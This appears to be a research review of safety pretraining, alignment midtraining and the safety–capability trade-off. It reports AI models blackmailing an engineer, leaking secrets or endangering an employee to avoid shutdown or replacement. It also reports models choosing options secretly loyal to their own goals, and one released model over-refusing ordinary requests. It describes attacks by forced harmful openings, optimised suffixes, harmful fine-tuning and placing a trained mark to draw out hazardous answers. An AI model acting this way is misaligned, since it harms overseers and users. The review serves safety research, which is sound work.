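If a tenth of the training sentences were toxic, an ordinary model would write toxic sentences about a tenth of the time. Conditional training teaches toxic and civil sentences under separate tokens, so a model can learn words and facts from the toxic ones and still write civil ones after the good token. But the model can still write toxic text, and anyone who can supply the bad token can presumably make it do so.

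The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of their text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the models' text, so these scores may exaggerate the improvement. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on 1.6 billion tokens of labelled text reduced toxicity much less than using labels from the start.

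Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on general tests, before and after further training on specific language tasks. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes these experiments, notes that filtering out the bad text gave better results on the coding test HumanEval. It also cites later work that reduced toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

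### Rewriting the web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with several changes to the text itself:

1. **Scoring.** Two classifiers rate each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers use the higher rating so that they miss less unsafe text.
2. **Rewriting.** A language model rewrites documents with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten text comes to about 100 billion tokens.
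3. **Refusal dialogues.** Documents with scores of 4 or 5 become conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
4. **Moral education.** A language model turns these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites.
5. **Harmfulness tags.** The researchers insert a special token at random positions in unsafe text, up to 5 percent of its length.

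The finished model can use the tags to avoid unsafe answers. As it writes, it keeps several possible continuations and calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest. If four continuations had tag probabilities of 30, 20, 2 and 1 percent, it would drop the first two even if they were the most probable text. This slows down each answer.

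Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, maths, code discussions and synthetic textbooks. Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed 44 percent of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11 percent. After post-training that included ordinary safety data, all the models seemed about equally safe. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their safety differed again. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

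| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning (%) | Average of nine general tests | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8 | 42.8 | 27.4 | 7.0 | 35.2 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 | 27.1 | 5.7 | 34.6 |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6 | 43.5 | 28.7 | 7.7 | 33.0 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Moral education added | 20.0 | 42.9 | 28.8 | 4.7 | 33.3 |
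| Harmfulness tags added | 8.4 | – | – | – | – |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly less safe after fine-tuning, while every other step made it safer. The average general score hardly changed, but two of the nine tests suggest a small loss. The score on maths problems fell from 7.0 to 4.7 percent, or about 30 fewer correct answers out of 1,319. Factual recall fell by about 2 points, perhaps because rewriting removed some details.

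Maini and colleagues claim that their method does not reduce performance, but they report no general capability scores for their safest model, the tagged one. A model that has to avoid half of its possible continuations could plausibly get worse at ordinary tasks.

### Safe facts and unsafe answers

Rewriting and filtering both rest on the assumption that safe text produces a safe model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this with an invented medical world, where they could control every fact the model learned. The world has thousands of drugs, each leading to a good or bad health outcome, and the training text states these facts in two directions. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, but the researchers count "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful because it answers the question a poisoner would ask.

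Researchers removed all the harmful statements and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. The model still learned the warnings, and it learned to go from an outcome to its cause from harmless examples such as "lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A". Post-training taught it to refuse harmful questions. But when the researchers forced the first word of the answer, it correctly named a harmful drug 30.6 percent of the time, and 43.2 percent after harmless fine-tuning. When they instead rewrote the harmful statements as descriptions of dangerous behaviour, the rates were higher, at 43.0 percent before fine-tuning and 62.0 percent after.

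This shows that a model can combine a safe fact with a general skill to give an unsafe answer. It is weaker evidence that models can discover hazardous facts missing from their training data, because the text already contained the link between drug B and heart failure. Li and colleagues also built a version in which drugs act through intermediate changes in the body, but its training text also includes the full chain from drug to outcome.

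The researchers also tried removing every mention of a bad outcome. Harmful answers almost disappeared, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Most of this drop is probably adjacent loss, because some of the harmless questions ask which drugs are dangerous, and the model had never seen those facts. If such questions made up a third of the test and the model got them all wrong, accuracy would fall from 73.5 to 49 percent without any loss elsewhere.

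### A verdict after every passage

Li and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, trains the model to check the safety of its text as it writes. They split the pretraining text into passages at sentence boundaries, use a small safety classifier to label each passage, and insert the label after it, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe: Violent". After an unsafe label, they add the end-of-text token so that the model learns to stop there. The post-training examples also include labels, with one at the start of each answer for the user's request.

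They don't report what share of the training tokens are verdicts. If a verdict with its markers takes about 8 tokens, verdicts would make up roughly 3 percent of the tokens for passages of 300 tokens and 6 percent for passages of 100 words. Shorter passages seem to make models more resistant to attack. In tests on 360-million-parameter models, attacks that forced a harmful opening succeeded 21 percent of the time with verdicts every 100 words and 39 percent with verdicts every 300.

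Producing the verdicts may take more computation than training on them. Labelling 100 billion tokens took about 3,200 processor hours, including longer hints that the researchers used in one variant. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that text would probably take under 1,000 hours on the same processors. The computation needed for labelling doesn't grow with the size of the model being trained, so it would matter much less for a large one.

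In the invented medical world, the method lowered harmful answers to 7.6 percent when the researchers forced the first word, and accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0 percent. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text. The baseline in the table had ordinary safety training but no verdicts.

| Test (%) | Baseline | With verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success with a harmful opening | 65.2 | 6.4 |
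| Attack success with an optimised suffix (AdvBench) | 44.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of six knowledge and common-sense tests | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 27.4 | 28.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| Helpful answers to ordinary requests | 93.7 | 96.0 |

The model became much harder to attack with prompts and lost at most 1 point on the general tests. In one variant, each verdict also included a short hint about the next passage. That variant scored 48.8 on the knowledge and common-sense tests, slightly above the baseline, so the small loss may be noise.

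### Fine-tuning without the verdicts

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their own models, and the model Maini and colleagues released, on either school maths or harmful answers. They tried each dataset unchanged, with 200 of their original post-training examples mixed in, and with safety verdicts inserted throughout. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Baseline (%) | Safety Pretraining (%) | Safety Reflection Pretraining (%) |
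|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, unchanged | 17.2 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
| Maths, 200 examples mixed in | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Maths, verdicts inserted | 25.8 | 55.9 | 0.8 |
| Harmful, unchanged | 83.7 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Harmful, 200 examples mixed in | 71.1 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| Harmful, verdicts inserted | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Neither kind of safety pretraining gave useful protection when the attacker's data was left unchanged. Training on ordinary maths problems made both models less safe than the baseline, and training on harmful examples made all three unsafe. The near-zero rates in the last row came from inserting verdicts into the attacker's data. Each verdict labels the harmful request unsafe and ends the answer, so the attack presumably teaches the model to stop. Inserting verdicts worked just as well on the baseline, which had none in its pretraining data.

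A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could insert verdicts into its customers' data. But nobody can do that once the weights are public, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't survive such fine-tuning.

The 56 percent for Maini and colleagues' model is hard to reconcile with the 8.4 percent they reported after their own maths fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used ordinary generation without the tag-avoiding search, which probably explains only part of the gap, since *Safety Pretraining* reports 20 percent without tags. Li and colleagues also used different harmful prompts and possibly a harsher fine-tuning run. How well the model's safety survives fine-tuning therefore seems to depend a good deal on the test.

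Safety training may also have made the released model less helpful. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 prompts that look harmful but aren't. But Li and colleagues found that the model refused ordinary requests, including one for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, and scored only 13.1 on IFEval. Different post-training data could explain part of that low score.

### Marking hazardous knowledge

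Token Inoculation applies labels to models that have already been through post-training. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) briefly continue pretraining these models, then fine-tune them. The method therefore acts later than the others, when the models already have the hazardous knowledge.

In one method, researchers put a special token, the mark, before hazardous sentences in the biology papers used for continued pretraining. They choose the sentences by comparing the wording with two sets of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and one about clinical care. About 40 percent of sentences get the mark. They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions. It learns to give the hazardous answer when the mark comes before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the mark is absent. The company that runs the model never supplies the mark, so users should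 get refusals.

The researchers compared this with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles hidden states on hazardous text, and with refusal training that leaves out the hazardous answers. The first number in each cell is the average MMLU score on biology, virology and subjects outside science and maths. The second is the score on WMDP's biology questions.

| Model | Original | Token Inoculation | RMU | Refusal training |
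|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.9 / 64.6 | 49.8 / 17.4 | 56.0 / 28.0 | 42.2 / 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 / 73.8 | 71.0 / 26.4 | 69.0 / 33.5 | 42.1 / 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 / 71.8 | 56.2 / 30.2 | 51.6 / 37.0 | 42.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.7 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 17.9 | 72.7 / 22.9 | 47.9 / 1.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 73.2 / 75.8 | 74.1 / 22.1 | 52.0 / 29.7 | 59.5 / 7.5 |

Token Inoculation kept more general knowledge than RMU in four of the five models, with lower WMDP scores in all of them. Lee and colleagues highlight that it retained 93 percent of the original MMLU score on Qwen2.5-14B, but the smallest Qwen model and the Llama model retained only about 78 percent. RMU may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison, since it lost 20 points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.5 on a similar Llama model in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. Those tests left out the subjects closest to biosecurity,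 but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the low WMDP scores don't mean the knowledge is gone. Refusals also account for part of the drop in MMLU. Qwen2.5-14B refused 33 of 166 harmless virology questions after Token Inoculation, compared with 97 after refusal training alone.

Open-ended questions are a better way to compare Token Inoculation with methods that erase knowledge. The original Qwen2.5-14B answered 34.3 percent of virology questions correctly, compared with 29.5 percent after Token Inoculation, 24.7 percent after RMU and 5.4 percent after another unlearning method, NPO. On hazardous questions, Token Inoculation mostly produced refusals, while RMU produced wrong answers, some of which still contained usable details such as materials or quantities. At least one of three judge models found such details in 13.8 percent of RMU's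 responses and 6.9 percent of Token Inoculation's.

Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it has to refuse. To test this, they fine-tuned models on data in which 30 to 100 percent of the hazardous answers were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge generally refused fewer harmless questions for each hazardous one they refused, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.54. This fits the earlier argument that a model trained on toxic text is easier to steer away from toxicity.

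The method offers no protection once an attacker has the weights, a case Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude from their threat model. Typing the mark into a question doesn't draw out hazardous information and slightly increases refusals. But someone who runs the model could, without further training, place the mark at the start of the answer, where fine-tuning taught the model to give hazardous information.

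### A new condition or a deeper change

If a safety signal reorganises a model's knowledge, the model should stay safer without the signal. Li and colleagues tested this by using verdicts only in pretraining, only in post-training, or in both.

| Verdicts used in | Harmful opening (%) | Optimised suffix, DirectHarm4 (%) | Optimised suffix, AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 65.2 | 19.1 | 44.0 |
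| Pretraining only | 57.6 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| Post-training only | 18.2 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Both stages | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Including verdicts only in pretraining barely helped against harmful openings and made the model easier to attack with optimised suffixes. Post-training alone provided most of the protection, which suggests that the model is safe mainly because it writes verdicts while it answers.

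Pretraining did improve the verdicts. The model recognised 87.6 percent of unsafe responses when it learned verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 61.0 percent when it learned them only in post-training. Its internal representation of harm may have become clearer. But Zhu and colleagues' probes showed that a model can recognise harm and still help, and fine-tuning on maths was enough to break the link between recognising harm and refusing to help.

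The other methods also seem to work mainly by adding a condition on behaviour. Conditional training and Token Inoculation do so by design. Maini and colleagues hope that tags will lead the model to represent safe and unsafe text differently, but their main experiments measure only its behaviour. After maths fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30 percent of the time when tags were added only in post-training, compared with about 8 percent when they were in pretraining. This is some evidence of a deeper change, although a condition trained over billions of tokens might also just be harder to remove by fine-tuning.

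### Models too small to show a loss

Most of the pretraining experiments could have missed a substantial loss of general capability. Maini and colleagues' models scored 27 to 29 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and about 20 percent on a common-sense test, where guessing gives 20. Both scores were so close to chance that they had little room to fall. Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models did better than chance on average, but their main comparison included no maths or coding tests. Korbak and colleagues' models were less than a tenth of that size.

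Token Inoculation is the exception, because its largest models started with MMLU scores above 70. One lost 5.5 points and the other gained 0.9. The researchers left maths and most science subjects out of that average, so a loss in reasoning could have gone unnoticed even in this study.

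## Training on documents about how an AI should behave

Pretraining text includes many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, and much of it describes machines that deceive people or resist shutdown. Some researchers think models learn how to behave from such text, so they add documents in which AI systems behave well. In small models, adding these documents has lowered general test scores by 2 to 5 points on average. A larger model showed no measurable loss, but later training had also removed most of the benefit.

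### What a model expects an AI to do

When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", a language model predicts what an AI assistant would do, based on examples in its training text. Suppose that text contains 1,000 passages in which an AI learns that it will be shut down, and the AI resists in 450 of them. A model that reproduced those frequencies would resist 45 percent of the time. If a developer added 4,000 passages in which the AI accepts the shutdown, the rate would fall to 450 in 5,000, or 9 percent.

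This invented example suggests why a small amount of text might have a large effect. Four thousand passages are a tiny part of a pretraining set, but in the example they outnumber all the other passages about that situation. They might also do little harm to general capability, because they mainly change what the model predicts about AI systems.

This work responds to a worry called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, such as deception or seeking power. To counter it, developers have a language model write documents about well-behaved AI systems, which they then mix into the pretraining or midtraining data as ordinary text. Unlike safety tags and reflections, which attach a signal to unsafe text, these documents describe how an AI acts and why.

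### Four versions of the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model trained on the unchanged text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two trained on the unchanged text plus synthetic documents, such as research papers, news articles and film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

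The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for many goals. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

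| Training text | Questions the documents covered (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Training on the aligned documents helped just as much on questions the documents didn't cover, so the model had not merely memorised answers. But both sets of questions have the same format and similar subjects, so a model could do well on all of them by learning to pick whichever option sounds more obedient.

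All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference tuning, which included ordinary safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on unchanged text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with aligned documents. The model trained with misaligned documents also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on unchanged text. This fits the earlier argument that exposure to bad text can make bad behaviour easier to train away.

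Most of the benefit came from adding the aligned documents during midtraining, the last tenth of training. A short extra stage at the end, with 500 million synthetic tokens, worked nearly as well. After post-training, the model given this short stage chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that saw aligned documents throughout and eleven times as much synthetic text. (These rates seem to come from tests without the added instruction.) A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model.

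### Which scores fell

Tice and colleagues also gave the post-trained models seven general tests:

| Test (%) | Unchanged text | Aligned documents throughout | Midtraining only | Extra stage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
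| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (letters within words) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues put the average loss at 2 to 4 points and call the safety tax minimal. Averaging the seven rounded scores gives a loss of 4.6 points for the model trained with documents throughout, and about 2 for the later versions. Calling the tax minimal seems too generous for the model with documents throughout, which lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores 50 percent, and the model lost about two thirds of its score above that level. MMLU scores fell by 6 points in both of the later versions, though the researchers describe them as largely consistent.

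They suspect that the web text itself explains much of this. Its creators had tuned their selection of documents to do well on tests that include MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so almost any addition might lower those scores. Scores on the other three tests hardly changed, which fits this explanation. But the filtered model's results are harder to explain, because it lost at most 2 points on any of those four tuned tests even though the filter replaced about 9 percent of its pretraining text.

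Chance may also have affected the scores. The order of the data differed between runs, and each run took about 20,000 processor hours, so repeating the runs to see how much scores vary would have taken too much computing. The comparison also leaves out the model trained on misaligned documents. If that model's scores had fallen as much, the likely cause would be synthetic text in general rather than what the model learned about AI from the documents.

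### No measurable loss after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, does include that control. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model, similar in size to its small reasoning model o4-mini, on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, or 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question answering, without safety training. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate science test, and on Codeforces programming problems didn't differ significantly.

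The models' behaviour didn't differ much either. On Tice and colleagues' questions, models trained on the aligned documents still did best and those trained on the misaligned ones did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On tests closer to ordinary conversation, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did at least as well as models trained on neither. When the models had to act as agents, for instance on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the averages for the three groups did not differ significantly.

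On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, models trained on the misaligned documents even behaved better than those trained on the aligned ones. OpenAI has no good explanation for such results, but suggests that training on documents about failures of alignment may help a model learn good behaviour from later training. If so, the misaligned documents help for the same reason as the aligned ones.

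Finding no loss of capability is weak evidence here that the documents do no harm, because the later training may have undone the harm along with the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the documents lower capability by 3 points and misalignment by 30, and that reasoning training then reverses nine tenths of both changes. The final model would be 3 points less misaligned and 0.3 points less capable, a loss too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect.

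Testing the models both before and after reasoning training would have helped to separate these cases. The scores would also have been more informative if the models had still behaved very differently at the end. OpenAI doesn't report the capability scores, and GPQA Diamond has so few questions that a loss as large as the average one Tice and colleagues found could easily go unnoticed.

### Documents that explain a specification

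Some developers write a model specification, which sets out how a model should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents that discuss such a specification, then fine-tune it on examples of the specified behaviour. They think training on examples alone often fails to generalise because the same examples fit many possible motives.

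A toy experiment shows that such documents can determine which motive a model learns from the same conversations. The researchers first trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different documents about a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set explained the preference by a concern for affordability, and the other by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing that preference. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to favour affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

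Li and colleagues also ran a more serious test, which put models in charge of a company's email. The model discovers that the company may replace it, and it can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on specification documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of such actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples with written reasoning, cut the rates only to 48 and 14 percent. But with enough of those examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The researchers' post on the method includes no general capability scores, so we can't tell from it whether the method reduced capability.

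Baines, Bostock and colleagues found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) that a few examples could override this kind of training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews, and wrote a charter requiring it to share out the work fairly, regardless of price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When later tests made the model choose between the charter and the cheapest crew, it followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The rate fell to 13 percent when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured the cheapest crew over the one required by the charter.

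The other 8,028 examples fit either motive and so did not favor the charter, which makes this result less surprising, but it is still a poor result for durability. As with refusal training, the model's knowledge lasted much longer than its trained behavior. The overridden model could describe the charter as well as before, and its answers still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

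Baines and colleagues also repeated the email experiment with conflicting examples in the fine-tuning data:

| Conflicting examples (%) | Misaligned actions by Qwen2.5-32B after specification documents (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 20 | 67 |

Without the documents, the rate was 65 percent when only 2 percent of the examples conflicted. The documents therefore made the model noticeably harder to corrupt, but when 20 percent of the examples conflicted, it behaved no better than the original chat model. Qwen3-32B, the other model tested, returned to its original rate only when 80 percent of the examples conflicted. This difference suggests that the durability of the effect depends a good deal on the model.

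### Compassion for animals

Later training can weaken the effect, even when that training is unrelated to the behaviour. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose to study compassion for animals because ordinary safety training includes little about it. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions and scored them on 26 questions about animal welfare.

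| Ordinary instruction examples | After documents (%) | After questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The last difference is not statistically significant. The early advantage of documents may also be partly due to volume, since that model trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens. Some of the effect did seem to last in a separate comparison with a model trained on documents about urban density. In that comparison, the animal documents made the model more compassionate towards people, and this lasted through instruction tuning.

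Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations. This test alone can't rule out a loss in maths or factual knowledge, and the null result is hard to interpret for the same reason as OpenAI's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they started from a chat model, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models, which may be why the effect faded faster.

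### Anthropic's production models

The post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should think and behave, together with stories about AI systems that live up to it. In one test, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic has applied the post's techniques, which also include better example conversations and more varied reinforcement learning, to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

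Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that the benefit survived reinforcement learning. Their experiment differed from OpenAI's in two ways, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded maths and coding. Anthropic's documents also explain a whole set of values, whereas OpenAI's describe choices between two actions. Anthropic's experiment shows that the documents work well together with further safety training, which is a much easier test than surviving training that is unrelated or opposed to safety.

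Training on more documents might make the effect stronger. In Anthropic's experiments, blackmail kept falling as the set of documents grew to 350 million tokens. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, which teaches a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a context marked by a special token. In a 120-billion-parameter model, misalignment fell as the set of documents grew to 300 million tokens, but was higher again at 1.8 billion. The same method didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter model.

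Kutasov and colleagues report no general capability benchmarks. Anthropic's continued use of the documents suggests that it considers any loss of capability tolerable. But its newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, so their public scores can't isolate the documents' effect on capability.

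## Whether the trade-off is fundamental

A trade-off is fundamental only if no method could avoid it. Safety training has lowered test scores by between 0 and about 30 points, and some of the largest losses depended on how the researchers trained the model. No theory so far proves that deep safety training has to reduce general capability. The strongest argument for an unavoidable loss concerns harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subject, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same facts.

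*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that trade-offs between safety and performance occur throughout engineering. For example, a control system built to withstand the worst possible disturbances performs less well on average. But the paper describes these trade-offs as poorly understood for language models.

### Safety and capability as directions

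Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to give the trade-off a mathematical shape. The theory assumes that a model encodes concepts as directions in its hidden states. Let $v$ be the direction that makes the model safer and $c$ the direction that makes it better at some task, both with length 1. Safety training shifts the hidden state by $\delta$, and the parts of this shift along $v$ and $c$ give the changes in safety and capability:

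$$\Delta_S=v\cdot\delta,\qquad \Delta_C=c\cdot\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|\le B$$

The budget $B$ limits how far training can move the hidden state, much as a KL penalty does. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Suppose that $B=1$ and the angle is 120 degrees, so the two directions partly oppose each other. The equation gives:

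| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 |

If training moves the hidden state straight along the safety direction, safety rises by 1 and capability falls by 0.5. If training leaves out the part of the shift that affects the task, safety still rises by 0.866 and capability doesn't fall at all. The whole loss comes from the last 13 percent of the safety gain. (The units are arbitrary, so a loss of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model has lost half its ability.)

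This is a good explanation of why gradient projection can work. It also suggests that averaging weights is wasteful. Going halfway back to the original model would leave a safety gain of 0.5 and a capability loss of 0.25, while the same budget allows a safety gain of 0.866 with no capability loss.

### A tax rate without a sign

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space $\mathcal{C}$ spanned by all the capability directions:

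$$\tau=\|P_{\mathcal{C}}\,v\|^2$$

With a single capability, this rate, $\tau$, is $\cos^2\alpha$, or 0.25 in the example. The most safety that training can add without changing capability is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, which is again 0.866. Sun and colleagues define the tax as a difference in test scores, which a developer can measure only after training, while Young's rate is meant to predict the loss beforehand.

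But squaring removes the sign, so a developer who measured only the tax rate couldn't tell whether the overlap would lower or raise capability. At an angle of 60 degrees, $\tau$ is also 0.25, yet moving straight along the safety direction would raise capability by 0.5.

The problem is worst at an angle of zero, where the equation reduces to $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$. Safety and capability then rise together, but Young calls this trade-off "linear and unavoidable". The equation gives an unavoidable loss at 180 degrees, where $\Delta_S=-\Delta_C$. Young may sometimes mean a direction that marks dangerous content, which training should move away from. The conclusion would then make sense, but the safety gain in the equation would have the wrong sign. Elsewhere, Young does derive a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also adds to safety. Reporting the signed cosine for each task would solve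 the problem.

Young also takes the small losses under null-space projection as a sign that the tax rate in current models is low, but this doesn't follow from the theory. Projection removes the part of the shift that affects capability, so to first order the loss is zero whatever the tax rate. A high rate would instead shrink the safety gain. Sun and colleagues' version of projection did reduce some of the safety gains, though it protected only two directions.

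Young also argues that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between two safety goals, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, if the goals pull that capability in opposite directions. This is true only when each gain is measured relative to the largest gain still available, because a restriction can't make possible an outcome that training couldn't have reached without it. Suppose the two goals are at right angles and have cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 with reasoning. Training can then improve both by 0.707, whether or not reasoning is held fixed.

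### Whether width reduces the overlap

In Young's theory, capabilities can overlap with safety for two reasons. Some overlap comes from the data, because two skills really do depend on the same thing. The rest comes from packing, since a model represents more features than it has dimensions and can't place all the unrelated ones exactly at right angles to each other. For a model whose hidden states have $d$ dimensions,

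$$\tau=\tau_0+R(d),\qquad R(d)\approx\frac{m'}{d}$$

where $\tau_0$ is the part fixed by the data, $m'$ is the number of capabilities that have no real connection with safety, and the approximation assumes that their directions are random. With 100 such capabilities, packing would add 0.1 to the tax rate at a width of 1,000 and only 0.025 at a width of 4,000.

If the wider model had 400 unrelated capabilities, though, packing would still add 0.1. Young acknowledges that scaling doesn't help when the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width. Larger models can do more things than smaller ones, but it isn't obvious how to count their capabilities, so the theory doesn't settle whether the tax will shrink as models grow.

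Young gives persuasion and chemistry as examples of overlap fixed by the data. Persuasive and manipulative writers both have to model the reader's beliefs, choose an emotional framing and anticipate objections. Advanced chemistry may likewise require the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds. The losses from this kind of overlap are mostly adjacent, while packing could affect any subject and so cause general loss.

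Researchers could test the theory by measuring each task's overlap with safety in a family of models of different sizes. If the overlap shrinks as the models get wider, the loss is an engineering problem, and if it levels off above zero, the loss may be fundamental. Young proposes this test but doesn't carry it out. A simpler test would be to measure the signed angles before safety training and use them to predict which scores will fall. If the predictions were no better than chance, we would have little reason to believe the theory.

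### When the change is large

Young's equations are first-order approximations, which treat every effect as linear. They work best for small changes, but deep safety training usually requires large ones.

For example, suppose a capability score is $10-xy$, and $x$ and $y$ both start at zero. To first order, changing either number has no effect, so the theory predicts no loss. Increasing both by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01, but increasing both by 1 lowers it by 1. The angles at the starting point can't be used to predict this larger loss.

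Young acknowledges that the directions may rotate during a large change. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) makes a related argument about safety lost in later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's representations, and the curvature of the loss can then link harmless training to safety, though the two might look independent if the representations stayed fixed.

Model averaging provides some evidence that the straight-line approximation fails. One of Hu and colleagues' merged Gemma models scored about 3 points higher on MMLU-Pro than a straight line between the two original models would predict. Their merges covered all of post-training, a much larger change than adding a few thousand refusals. This error favoured the developer, but another method could produce a model that scores below the line.

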